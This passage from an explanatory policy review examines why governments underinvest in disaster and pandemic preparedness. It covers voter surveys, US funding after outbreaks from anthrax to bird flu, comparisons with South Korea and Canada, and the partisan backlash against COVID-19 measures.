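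The figure is also an average over projects that governments chose to fund. If they chose the most urgent ones first, the next dollar would achieve less than the average. However, the calculation counts only property and crops, so it leaves out any lives saved. It also covers only floods, storms, fires and earthquakes in one country, where damage occurs somewhere every year. The same method would not work for a catastrophe that happens once a century, because there would be almost no damage records to compare.

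### Do voters have good reason to be wary?

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters were myopic because they "seem interested only in the cure". *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) showed that fully rational voters could behave the same way. In its formal model, politicians know their own motives better than voters do. Voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters, yet re-elect them at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

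The reasoning depends on some politicians being corrupt and on voters not knowing how likely a disaster is. Suppose 80 out of 100 politicians are honest, and a dam is worth building in a quarter of places. Honest politicians build only where a dam is needed, so 20 of them build. All 20 corrupt politicians build, because they profit from the contract. A voter who sees a dam going up should therefore think it only 50% likely that the politician is honest, down from 80%. Honest politicians who expect this reaction have a reason not to build dams even where they are needed.

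*Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann, 2023) tested a related possibility, that voters expect preparedness to fail. The experiment took place in southern Malawi, which floods almost every year, so respondents had little reason to doubt that another flood would come. In each of six rounds, they chose between two hypothetical candidates for parliament. The experiment randomly varied whether each candidate had worked on preparedness or relief, and whether that work had succeeded.

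Respondents rewarded effort on relief more than effort on preparedness, but when they learned that the preparedness had worked, they valued it about as much as effective relief. There were also signs that people who repeatedly saw preparedness succeed became more willing to reward it. The experiment therefore supports the general point that voters can doubt preparedness without being short-sighted. But Hartmann found no evidence that corruption explained respondents' doubts, as it does in Gailmard and Patty's model.

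### Experience and information

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. Support for preparedness was not systematically related to the disasters respondents reported in their own households, or to recorded damage and injuries in their counties. If doubt were the problem, living through a disaster might be expected to increase that support. More patient respondents did favour preparedness more, but the most patient third gave it only about $2 million more than the least patient.

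Information made more difference than experience. One randomly chosen group read that investing more in preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the average amount for preparedness from about $44 million to about $50 million, with similar effects on Republicans and Democrats. The increase was modest for such a dramatic claim, and the survey measured it straight away, so it may not have lasted.

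A second experiment described a local dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage. Support, on a scale from 10 to 100, was less than 5 points higher when the dam cost $2 million than when it cost $14 million. People evidently noticed the price, but most had already decided for other reasons.

Public opposition to preparedness looks mild in Bechtel and Mannino's figures, although they presented their results as an explanation of it. The median respondent gave preparedness 48% of the money. By their count, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so preparedness received around 3% of the total. Government could therefore spend a good deal more on preparedness without voters having to change their minds.

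### A governor who spends on prevention

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) extended this challenge in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (published in the *Journal of Politics* in April 2026). They used "prevention" to mean measures taken before a disaster, and surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% favoured prioritising prevention over relief and 20% favoured the reverse. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

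The most direct reply to Healy and Malhotra was an experiment about a governor seeking re-election. Respondents read that the governor had either raised spending on prevention or relief, funded by higher taxes and cuts elsewhere, or declined to raise it. Raising prevention spending improved the governor's standing 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

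These respondents learned from the survey what the governor had done, whereas voters in a real election may never find out. That could explain why the experiment's results differ from the earlier election results. The two studies also measured different kinds of relief, since Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded payments to individuals, and nobody in the survey had received a cheque. The survey also defined prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which gave respondents little reason for the doubt Hartmann found about whether prevention works.

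Gilens and colleagues also looked beyond surveys and found 11 referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects over a similar period. One more defeat would have lowered the approval rate for preparedness to 73%, so the safest reading is that it does about as well as other measures. Some of the votes also followed a disaster, when supporters had reason to expect success.

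Timing may also have affected the survey results. Between 2021 and 2023, as COVID-19 became less salient, support for more spending fell by 6.6 points for prevention and 3.0 points for relief, though most people still put prevention first.

### What legislators believe about voters

Politicians may underestimate how much voters care about preparedness. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators thought voters cared more about relief. Gilens and colleagues found that people who saw their state's spending and past disaster losses wanted, on average, about six times the current amount for each of preparedness and relief.

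Correcting that mistake might not be enough. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, reports that legislators respond to what they think voters want but remain more willing to spend on relief. This may be a reasonable judgement about elections. Even if relief and preparedness are equally popular in a survey, relief may win votes that preparedness doesn't, because people remember receiving it.

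Some voters may not hold government responsible for preparedness. Wehde and Nowlin found in *Public Attribution of Responsibility for Disaster Preparedness across Three Levels of Government* that residents of the US Atlantic and Gulf coasts assigned governments only limited responsibility for preparing for hurricanes. Voters who think households should prepare for themselves have little reason to reward politicians for preparedness.

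### Katrina, and catastrophes without precedent

A big enough disaster can make preparedness popular for a while. Engineers had warned for years about the levees in California's Central Valley. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, the state's voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control, with 64% in favour. Supporters of the measure had cited Katrina in their ballot argument. It won 67% of the vote in Los Angeles County, where few people would benefit directly.

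Interest in flood protection soon faded even in New Orleans. Healy and Malhotra cite surveys in which 30% of residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as a top rebuilding priority in late 2006, and only 2% named hurricane protection in mid-2008. The questions were not identical, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. US pandemic budgets have risen and fallen in a similar way.

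The Los Angeles result may also help explain why personal exposure made no difference in Bechtel and Mannino's survey. Almost every American adult had seen a flooded city on television, even if their own street had never flooded. Some catastrophic risks have no such footage. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argued that societies neglect these risks because they cannot learn from experience. The title refers to the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Societies can see a fishery declining and learn to manage it, but they may get no such practice with a rare catastrophe.

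Wiener named three causes of the neglect of catastrophic risks. The first is what he called the unavailability heuristic. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, and they have no example of these catastrophes to recall. The second is mass numbing, in which concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible victims. The third is underdeterrence, in which the threat of punishment or liability has too little effect because a catastrophe could exceed what anyone responsible could pay or destroy the institutions that would hold them to account.

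The public is often more worried than experts about familiar dangers that have just struck. Wiener expected the public to be less worried than experts about rare catastrophes, and thought the inability to learn from them was the best argument for acting early. He also warned that precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own. For example, a laboratory that collects dangerous viruses to prepare for a pandemic might release one.

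None of the surveys on preparedness tests Wiener's argument directly, because they covered disasters in general, or floods and epidemics that respondents knew well. The broad support in these surveys may not extend to a danger without precedent.

### Preferences, information or politicians' beliefs

For familiar disasters, most people favour preparedness when someone describes it to them, and many would pay for it, so voters' preferences are probably not the main obstacle. But voters lack information about who has provided preparedness and whether it worked. Legislators who expect no credit for it have little reason to publicise what they do, which can help to keep voters uninformed.

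A few cases suggest that preparedness gets more support when people can see it. After September 11, 2001, the US government spent heavily on airport security, which every passenger could see. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and residents. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, when a Democratic president was in office, the Democrats' share of the vote moved 1.9% more in their favour in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra called this only suggestive, because those counties may have differed in other ways.

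Even if prevention spending is publicised, voters may oppose it because they think it wasteful or because their party does not support it. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short, one of the researchers behind the governor experiment, told officials they were wrong to fear punishment for spending on prevention. He thought backlash unlikely if the spending was not wasteful, both parties supported the project, and officials explained what losses it would avoid. Explaining avoided losses is hardest for a catastrophe that has never happened, because officials have no past losses to cite and voters may not believe the danger is real.

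## What did rising and falling attention do for pandemic preparedness?

In the two decades before COVID-19, the United States had six disease alarms: the anthrax letters of 2001, SARS in 2003, avian influenza in 2005, H1N1 swine flu in 2009, Ebola in 2014 and Zika in 2016. Health experts often describe the response to them as panic and neglect, a pattern in which money and attention surge during an outbreak and fall away after it. Emergency money mostly followed this pattern, but several of the agencies and laws created in response to the alarms lasted.

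### What Congress had already heard

In early 2020 Ellen Carlin, a Georgetown University researcher who had once worked for the House of Representatives, kept hearing politicians say that nobody could have predicted the pandemic. She and a graduate student decided to count how often experts had told Congress about the risk. In *Assessing US Congressional Exposure to the Issue of Emerging Infectious Disease Risk* (*Health Security*, 2022), Carlin and Remmel searched the Congressional Record for keywords and identified 167 hearings on emerging infectious diseases from 1995 to 2019, with 860 witness appearances. They treat hearings as a rough measure of what members of Congress knew.

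Some of the hearings covered problems that COVID-19 later caused. *If 167 hearings didn't prepare Congress for the COVID pandemic, what will?* (Field, 2022) describes one in 2009 on the disruption from closing schools, one in 2014 on the difficulty of developing drugs and vaccines against coronaviruses, and one in 2016 on how a biological threat could overwhelm hospitals. Carlin and Remmel concluded that lawmakers' ignorance was not the reason the country was unprepared.

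Congress held an average of 6.7 of these hearings a year. It held 20 in 2005, when avian influenza was spreading around the world, but only two in 2008, partly because that year had a presidential election and ended in a financial crisis. The Senate banking committee and the House education committee never held a hearing on the subject, although a pandemic was bound to disrupt both the economy and schools.

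The count of hearings is a better guide to alarm about new diseases than to Congress's interest in health generally. *Informing Pandemic Preparedness Through a Digital Global Health Security Library* (Carlin, Graeden and colleagues, 2022) describes an online library that includes the same number of hearings. Carlin and colleagues built it with 26 search terms, such as "pandemic" and "biodefense", and left out documents only about established diseases such as HIV and malaria. They also noted that the hearings often responded to outbreaks already under way. Hearings are easy to hold, however, so budgets and laws are a stricter test of what attention achieved.

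### Anthrax and SARS

The anthrax letters killed five people within weeks of the September 11 attacks. In January 2002 President George W. Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism spending bill, including $1.1 billion for preparedness, disease surveillance and extra hospital capacity. Many of the roughly 2,000 American laboratories bought equipment, hired staff and began to operate around the clock, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories in three countries, but the surge in laboratory spending was brief.

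Congress also passed laws that lasted longer. In 2002 it authorised federal grants for state and local health departments to prepare for emergencies, and these grants still exist. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 authorised more than $5 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines against biological weapons. For most programmes, though, an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must still provide the money each year.

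SARS had much less effect on American law. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, estimated that the country had eight cases and no deaths. Congress added some money to spending bills, but a global disease surveillance network that then-Senator Joe Biden proposed in 2002 passed the Senate and failed in the House. Roll Call's *Congress Has Thin Legislative Record on Combating Disease Outbreaks* (2014) counted only four bills in twenty years that mentioned Ebola by name, excluding those on bioterrorism and spending. None of the four reached a vote by the full House or Senate.

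Spending driven by fear of terrorism also provided some protection against natural disease. Robert Kadlec, a former Senate aide who worked on preparedness law, told Roll Call that an Ebola vaccine had once seemed useful only for saving great apes. Because officials worried that terrorists might use the virus, researchers were already working on vaccines when Ebola broke out in West Africa. A biotechnology industry representative thought that many of those products would have been further along by then with steadier funding.

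### Avian influenza and the 2006 Act

The H5N1 strain of avian influenza first killed people in 1997. American interest grew after October 2004, when a production failure at one plant cut off half the country's supply of injectable seasonal flu vaccine. In 2005 H5N1 reached Europe, and Hurricane Katrina raised doubts about the government's readiness for any disaster. That November, the Bush administration asked for $7.1 billion in emergency money, mostly to expand vaccine manufacturing.

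The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007), by Congress's own research staff, gives the amounts that Congress provided to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for pandemic flu:

| Fiscal year | Regular budget | Emergency money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $50 million | none | $50 million |
| 2005 | $99 million | $83 million | $182 million |
| 2006 | $63 million | $5,620 million | $5,683 million |
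| 2007 | $100 million | none | $100 million |

HHS had far more to spend in 2007 than the table suggests, because the administration had planned to spend the money over three years and Congress provided the first two instalments within fiscal year 2006. The 98% fall in a single year is therefore weaker evidence of panic and neglect than it appears.

The third instalment, of $1.16 billion, is better evidence of neglect, because Congress had not provided it by November 2007, though loss of interest was only part of the reason. Congress put $625 million for pandemic flu into an Iraq war funding bill, which Bush vetoed, and left the money out of the replacement. Another $764 million was in a health and education bill that he vetoed in November. The administration had asked for $1.19 billion for that year, so preparedness lost money that both sides had at some point supported, in disputes mostly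 about other things.

The law that came out of this period outlived the alarm. In 2005 the Senate created a subcommittee on bioterrorism and preparedness, led by the Republican Richard Burr and the Democrat Ted Kennedy. Its work became the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which Bush signed in December 2006, a year after the peak in hearings. Inglesby (2023), in *Preparing for and Responding to Future Public Health Security Threats*, describes what it changed:

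- It put HHS in charge of the federal medical response to emergencies and created a senior official, the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, to coordinate it.
- It set up the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to help companies through the late stages of developing drugs and vaccines, when many promising products failed for lack of money.
- It renewed the grants to state and local health departments and required common standards of preparedness.

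Inglesby directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had campaigned for some of these measures, so his high opinion of the Act is unsurprising. But his account of its survival can easily be checked against the record. Congress renewed the Act in 2013 and 2019, with sponsors from both parties, before it lapsed in 2023. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) likewise describes sixteen years in which presidents and congressional leaders of both parties supported such programmes. Most voters would not have known the programmes existed, so this support can't have depended on public attention.

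Legislators found it easier to agree on powers than to pay for them. The 2019 renewal allowed HHS to use its Public Health Emergency Fund before formally declaring an emergency, but Congress put no money into the fund. Its balance in 2026 was $56,508, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026).

### Swine flu, Ebola and Zika

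H1N1 reached the United States in the spring of 2009, and Congress passed emergency funding in June. CDC spent $600 million on its own response and distributed $1.4 billion to state and local agencies. The government also handed out more than 85 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that protect health workers, from its national stockpile. It did not replace them (Witek and Schwartz, 2022, *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*), and hospitals ran short in 2020.

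Only two people caught Ebola inside the United States in 2014, yet Americans in one poll ranked it as the country's third most urgent health problem. In November the Obama administration requested $1.83 billion for the CDC, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress provided $1.77 billion in December, for work at home and abroad. It also committed $1 billion to the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort to help countries detect and control outbreaks. The White House set up a pandemic office in its National Security Council.

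Much of this was gone within five years. The Trump administration dissolved the White House office within its first two years. Funding for global health security fell by half in 2019, and CDC's staff in China dropped from about 47 to about 14. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security stopped its yearly modelling of how a pandemic would affect the country's infrastructure, after officials argued about whether it was worth doing.

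Zika caused alarm because infection during pregnancy could lead to severe birth defects. The administration requested more than $1.89 billion on February 22, 2016 (Epstein and Lister, *Zika Response Funding*, 2016). Congress approved $1.1 billion on September 28 (Congressional Research Service, *Zika Response Funding*, later edition), after a long dispute, partly over whether clinics linked to Planned Parenthood could receive any of it. By then, the summer mosquito season was nearly over in most of the country. Months of news coverage had been enough to secure some funding, but only after a long delay.

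Regular spending on preparedness shrank through the alarms over avian flu, H1N1, Ebola and Zika. The Hospital Preparedness Program is the only federal programme specifically for preparing hospitals and other health services for emergencies. *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) found consistent reductions in its budget from 2003 to 2018. Funding for state and local public health fell by 17% between 2011 and 2021, according to Field. Emergency money could not easily make up for this. A health department can spend a one-year grant on masks, but it has trouble recruiting a laboratory scientist when the money for the salary will run out.

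Congress tried once before COVID-19 to break this pattern. In 2018 it created the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund, which CDC can use when the health secretary declares an emergency or judges that one may be imminent. *Cole and Brooks Tout Importance of Funding Pandemic Preparedness & Response*, published by the Ripon Society, a Republican policy group, quotes Representative Susan Brooks saying that the aim was to avoid always waiting for emergency bills. The fund began with $50 million. By 2026, Congress had added $225 million through regular budgets and $600 million through COVID-19 emergency laws, so most of the fund's money still came during a crisis.

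### COVID-19, from emergency to exhaustion

The first COVID-19 emergency law took eleven days from request to signature in 2020. By April 2024 CDC had received $25.2 billion directly from the COVID-19 laws, about 14 times what it got for Ebola. By September 2024 it had awarded nearly $60 billion in COVID-19 grants to state, tribal and local agencies. That total includes money that Congress had first given to other parts of HHS, and a small share came from regular budgets.

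Congress funded pandemic relief much more readily than preparation for the next pandemic. In March 2021, President Biden signed the American Rescue Plan, which cost about $1.9 trillion and was mostly relief. Later that month he proposed $30 billion over four years to prevent future pandemics. By November, the House version of his social spending bill included only about $10 billion for public health and preparedness combined, and the Senate did not pass that version.

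When Biden made the proposal, a quarter of Americans still named the coronavirus as the country's most important problem. By July only 8% did. Fading attention may not have caused the cut, because the whole package was shrinking to win every Democratic vote in the Senate. But the episode suggests that preparedness had few defenders when negotiators needed savings, even though the pandemic was still killing large numbers of people.

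In March 2022, congressional leaders removed about $15 billion for COVID-19 from a government funding bill. The White House had asked for $22.5 billion. Some House Democrats had objected that part of the money would come from aid already promised to their states. The money was mainly for vaccines, treatments and tests for the current pandemic, so Congress was losing interest in the response as well as in preparedness. The large winter wave of infections had just receded, and legislators had little to fear from voters if they dropped the funding.

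Congress nevertheless passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act that December, inside the annual spending law. The act created a new White House office for pandemic policy, supported the use of genetic sequencing to track diseases, and allowed BARDA to pay manufacturers to keep spare capacity ready. It also required the Senate to confirm future CDC directors. As with the 2006 Act, legislators from both parties completed it after most of the public had stopped paying attention. Funding was again slower to arrive, and the White House office still had none when Inglesby testified in May 2023.

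The pandemic raised CDC's regular budget. Its core public health funding stayed between roughly $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, then rose by 9.0% in 2022 and 11.2% in 2023. It has been flat since, and consumer prices have risen by about a fifth since 2021, so little of the increase is left in real terms. The American Rescue Plan provided much of the money for a five-year, $5 billion programme to hire public health staff and modernise data systems. When that programme ends in November 2027, health departments may have no way to pay the people they hired.

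### What South Korea kept

An outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease, alarmed South Korea in 2015. It infected 186 people and killed 38. Almost half of those infected caught it in hospitals, and the country lost an estimated $2.6 billion in tourism revenue. The government drew up 48 reform tasks. It designated regional infectious disease hospitals with isolation rooms, and changed the law so that officials could trace infected people through security cameras and their phones and bank cards. It also created a procedure for approving new diagnostic tests in an emergency.

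This procedure made a visible difference in 2020. The United States and South Korea both gave emergency approval to COVID-19 test kits on February 4. South Korea had brought in private companies at the end of January, and within about a month it was running 10,000 tests a day in a population of 50 million. American testing stalled, partly because the CDC's first test was faulty.

Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, traces the difference to the events that produced each country's rules. The United States created its emergency approval process after the anthrax attacks, mainly to get drugs and vaccines to large numbers of people after an attack. South Korea created its process after an outbreak that officials had to contain by finding cases. Later revisions in both countries strengthened the original purpose. The United States authorised COVID-19 vaccines quickly, while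 South Korea was slow to do so. On this account, attention left lasting capacity in both countries, but each government had prepared for a repeat of the event that prompted its rules.

Canada is a less encouraging case. After SARS infected 374 people in Toronto and killed 44 of them, the federal government founded the Public Health Agency of Canada and stockpiled protective equipment. Around a decade later, the government took control of the agency's staff and budget away from its chief doctor. Spending on stockpile warehouses fell from $7.7 million in 2010–11 to $2.5 million in 2019, when officials threw away two million expired masks. In late 2018, an early-warning unit that monitored outbreaks worldwide was told to focus on domestic issues.

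Witek and Schwartz compare these three countries using a theory called atrophy of vigilance, which predicts that precautions begin to relax within a year or two of a disaster and are badly decayed within ten. COVID-19 reached Canada 17 years after SARS, but it reached South Korea less than five years after MERS, so South Koreans may not have had time to forget. But Taiwan, which suffered from SARS in the same year as Canada, set up a national health command centre in 2004 and still ran its COVID-19 response from there in 2020. Time alone evidently doesn't determine whether precautions last, though Taiwan also had unusual reasons to stay alert to outbreaks in China.

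The United States also fits the theory badly, because the Ebola scare was only about five years old and officials had not lost their vigilance. From January to August 2019, the federal government ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza pandemic. Agencies ended up arguing over who was in charge, and states were unsure what equipment was in the stockpile, much as happened when COVID-19 arrived a few months later. Witek and Schwartz blame political leaders for not acting on their own staff's findings. They suggest giving preparedness bodies more independence, for example by requiring a special majority to override their advice.

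Three countries are too few to separate the effects of institutions, recent experience and culture. South Koreans may also have accepted more intrusive measures than Americans would have. In a March 2020 survey, 78% agreed that the government should ease human rights protections to help contain the virus.

### Was money the problem?

Most people who describe panic and neglect think the remedy is steady funding. Marty Makary, a Johns Hopkins professor who later became head of the Food and Drug Administration, disagreed. In *Remarks to the Senate HELP committee*, Makary (2023) called it a "false narrative" that too little federal money was to blame for the country's pandemic response, which he considered "a case study in bureaucratic failure".

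His evidence was mostly about speed and priorities. A Johns Hopkins student had built a COVID-19 tracker, but the CDC, with its 21,000 employees, had not. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had a budget of $42 billion but did not quickly find out how the virus spread or how long infected people should isolate. By his team's count, the NIH spent 2.2 times as much on ageing research as on COVID-19 research in 2020, and took five months to send money to the COVID-19 projects it had chosen.

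These examples concern research during the pandemic. They don't explain why the stockpile was short of masks or why local health departments had lost funding, and money plainly mattered for both. But Makary's argument is hard to dismiss for testing, where the United States had ample money and South Korea had better procedures. Later evidence also supports him. In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported on the two main federal preparedness grant programmes, which together cost nearly $900 million a year. It found that the programmes do not adequately track whether states can respond effectively to an emergency, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report Finds Public Health Emergency Readiness Programs Lack Formal Coordination* (2026).

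Carlin puts more weight on funding. In her view, the government already had the authority to prepare for COVID-19 without sweeping new laws, but it failed to fund work to close the gaps that the hearings had exposed. The two explanations may be connected, because an agency that gets a large sum every few years and has to spend it quickly is unlikely to become good at spending or planning.

### Preparedness funding in 2026, and bird flu

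The Trump administration has proposed much deeper cuts than neglect alone would produce. For fiscal year 2026 it sought to cut the main federal grants for state and local emergency preparedness by 52%, according to ASPPH, an association of public health schools. Congress rejected that cut. It reduced CDC's whole preparedness and response budget by less than 3%, from $938 million to $913 million, and left the agency's core funding almost unchanged at $9.2 billion. It also wrote the amounts for individual CDC programmes into law, whereas before they had appeared only as instructions in an accompanying document.

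CDC lost staff and grants even though its budget stayed level, so budget totals don't show most of the damage. Its workforce shrank by about 3,600, or 28%, between the end of fiscal year 2024 and May 2026, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). The group campaigns for a larger CDC budget, but official records also show that HHS had terminated 444 CDC grants, with $5.78 billion still unspent, by mid-May 2026.

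The administration requested $5.5 billion for CDC for fiscal year 2027, a reduction that comes partly from moving programmes to other agencies. After adjusting for those moves, the Congressional Research Service puts the cut at about 18%, while Trust for America's Health, which also counts reductions to the programmes being moved, puts it at 31%. Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*, judged in October that Congress would clearly reject the plan for a second time. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its health spending bill in mid-November, more than six weeks after the fiscal year began (KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026)).

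Few people named disease in Gallup's open question that year, so almost no voters seem to have been demanding this resistance to cuts. Legislators who knew the programmes protected the budgets anyway, but did not increase them. That protection is the opposite of what you would expect from panic and neglect in a quiet period.

In 2005, when the United States had no human cases of H5N1 bird flu, Congress began providing emergency money that eventually totaled $6.1 billion. After the virus spread among American dairy cattle in 2024, it infected about 70 people in the country, but the Congressional Research Service's list of large emergency appropriations for CDC includes nothing for it. There was some reason for the calmer reaction, since most of the American infections were mild, whereas more than half of the people known to have caught the virus worldwide by 2007 had died. Many people were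 also tired of hearing about pandemics.

CDC's budget for emerging and animal-borne diseases rose by $21 million, or less than 3%, in 2026, but other pandemic programs lost funding or were at risk of losing it. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration awarded the drug company Moderna about $590 million to develop vaccines against pandemic influenza, including bird flu. The Trump administration cancelled the award in May. A year later, the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026) reported that CDC's network for detecting viruses in sewage would run out of money unless Congress provided more in the next budget. CDC had set up the network for COVID-19 and was now also using it to look for bird flu and measles.

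## What did the backlash against COVID-19 measures cost?

American preparedness weakened after COVID-19 partly because of fatigue and tight budgets, but also because disease control became a partisan issue. Opponents of the emergency measures won changes that will affect how governments can respond to the next outbreak. Some of those changes addressed real faults in the response, so not all of them were losses.

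### A party gap within days

*Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2021) surveyed 3,000 American adults between March 20 and 23, 2020, a week after President Trump declared a national emergency. It compared Democrats with Republicans after adjusting for age, gender, race, marital status, income, education, state and how urban the county was. The table gives the party gap in percentage points for seven behaviours and, for comparison, the gap between people with family incomes of $150,000 and $50,000.

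| Behaviour | All respondents | Democrats minus Republicans | Higher minus lower income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washed hands more often | 85% | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| Avoided gatherings | 77% | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Avoided contact with others | 66% | 17.3 | 7.8 |
| Looked for information on COVID-19 | 55% | 19.3 | 0.2 |
| Bought hand sanitiser | 41% | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Quarantined themselves | 36% | 11.8 | 2.4 |
| Changed travel plans | 33% | 6.3 | 14.9 |

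The partisan division began as a difference of degree, since most people in both parties were avoiding gatherings. Democrats and Republicans also gave similar support to some measures, such as restrictions on domestic travel.

The gap in reported caution between Democrats and Republicans did not consistently disappear when Gadarian and colleagues accounted for local deaths, local rules and the news people followed. Accounting for local conditions mattered because the first large American outbreaks were in Democratic areas such as Seattle and New York, which might have explained the gap. The researchers could not rule out that Democrats exaggerated their caution and Republicans understated theirs.

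*A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) combined smartphone location data, which are harder to exaggerate than survey answers, with 13,334 survey responses collected from April 2020 to February 2021. It found that the party gap lasted throughout, even among people at heightened risk of dying from the virus. *The Politics of the Gender Gap in COVID-19* (Burton, Gadarian and colleagues, 2023) used six rounds of a panel survey and found that party differences were larger than those between men and women.

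### Attention, burdens or politicians

Canada's experience suggests that intense attention does not divide people on its own, even if it draws in bystanders who judge a new issue by their party loyalties. In *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (2020), Merkley and colleagues studied tweets by members of parliament, Google searches and opinion surveys from the early weeks of the pandemic. The virus dominated the news in Canada too, but they found no member of parliament playing down the danger, and supporters of the different parties took it about equally seriously.

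The burden of the restrictions is a more plausible cause, since about 3.9 billion people were under stay-at-home orders by April 2020, but the American partisan gap had already appeared in March, when the earliest state orders were only days old. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Palace, Madan and colleagues, 2026), a review of later research, describes a study of 6,383 American adults in which party predicted support for restrictions better than losing a job or wages did. Britain had long national lockdowns without an American-style split because the Labour opposition mostly supported them. When about 100 Conservative MPs voted against COVID passes in December 2021, the measure passed with Labour's votes.

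Politicians' statements fit the timing best. The Trump administration was comparing the virus to seasonal flu as early as January 2020, and Republican leaders talked about China and business while Democrats talked about health. Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky argue in their book *Pandemic Politics* that Americans heard different accounts of the threat depending on whom they listened to, according to American Purpose's *Shana Kushner Gadarian on Politics and the Pandemic*. Gadarian and colleagues also cite earlier research in which Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about Ebola when Barack Obama was president, so Republicans are not always the less worried party.

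None of this evidence comes from experiments. Politicians follow their voters as well as lead them, and Canada and Britain differ from the United States in many other ways. Canada's consensus also weakened as the measures continued. In early 2022 truck drivers opposed to vaccine mandates blocked central Ottawa for weeks, and several Conservative politicians supported them. Public attention gave politicians a reason to take sides. Leaders' messages probably started the American division, and the burden of the rules probably sustained it.

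### Where the critics had a case

School closures are the strongest example of a measure that did too much harm for too long. *The Consequences of Remote and Hybrid Instruction During the Pandemic* (Goldhaber et al., 2022) found that pupils in high-poverty American schools that taught remotely for most of the 2020–21 school year lost about half a year's normal progress in maths. Denmark had begun reopening its primary schools in April 2020, so American officials had evidence from abroad about reopening well before that school year started.

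In *The pandemic debate the US isn't having*, a 2026 commentary from the University of Minnesota's Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy (CIDRAP), the center's director, Michael Osterholm, defends the officials. He writes that they were reacting to the deaths of more than 1,500 children, most of them in 2021 and 2022. But American schools closed in March 2020, before nearly all of those deaths. The deaths are a better argument for caution later in the pandemic than for the original decision to close schools, which officials made when they knew little about the risk to children or how much children spread the virus.

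Some rules never had much evidence behind them. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease adviser, told House investigators in January 2024 that the advice to stay six feet apart "sort of just appeared". Many schools could not fit all their pupils into classrooms at that distance, so the rule helped keep them closed.

Critics also objected to who was making the rules. Governors renewed emergency orders for months without a vote in the legislature. In October 2020, Michigan's supreme court struck down the law its governor had relied on. In May 2021, Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution so that a governor's emergency declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Jonathon Hauenschild of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills for states, argued that governors had delegated much of their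 authority to health officials, often ones they had appointed. ALEC's model bill appears to have inspired dozens of bills, according to Kaiser Health News.

### What the state laws do

Legislators in every state proposed limits on public health powers. A Kaiser Health News analysis, summarised by Becker's Hospital Review, found that more than half the states had passed at least one such limit by September 2021. At least 16 states had restricted health officials' power to require masks, quarantine or isolation. The Network for Public Health Law's *Analysis of State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections* (2022) counted 185 laws enacted between January 2021 and May 20, 2022. Of these, 61 affected emergency orders, 60 dealt with vaccines and 10 with masks.

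The number of states depends on which laws are counted. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2022), using a narrower definition, found 21 states with new limits on the executive's emergency health orders by the same date. Fourteen states then passed laws that limited or reallocated public health authority between May 2022 and December 2023, according to a letter to Congress from ADLM, an association for laboratory medicine. These counts can't be added together because some states may have acted in both periods. LawAtlas' *Laws Addressing Public Health Authority to Respond to Emergencies*, a database that runs to December 2023, shows that most states have legislated on the subject since 2021, but its total includes laws that strengthened health authorities.

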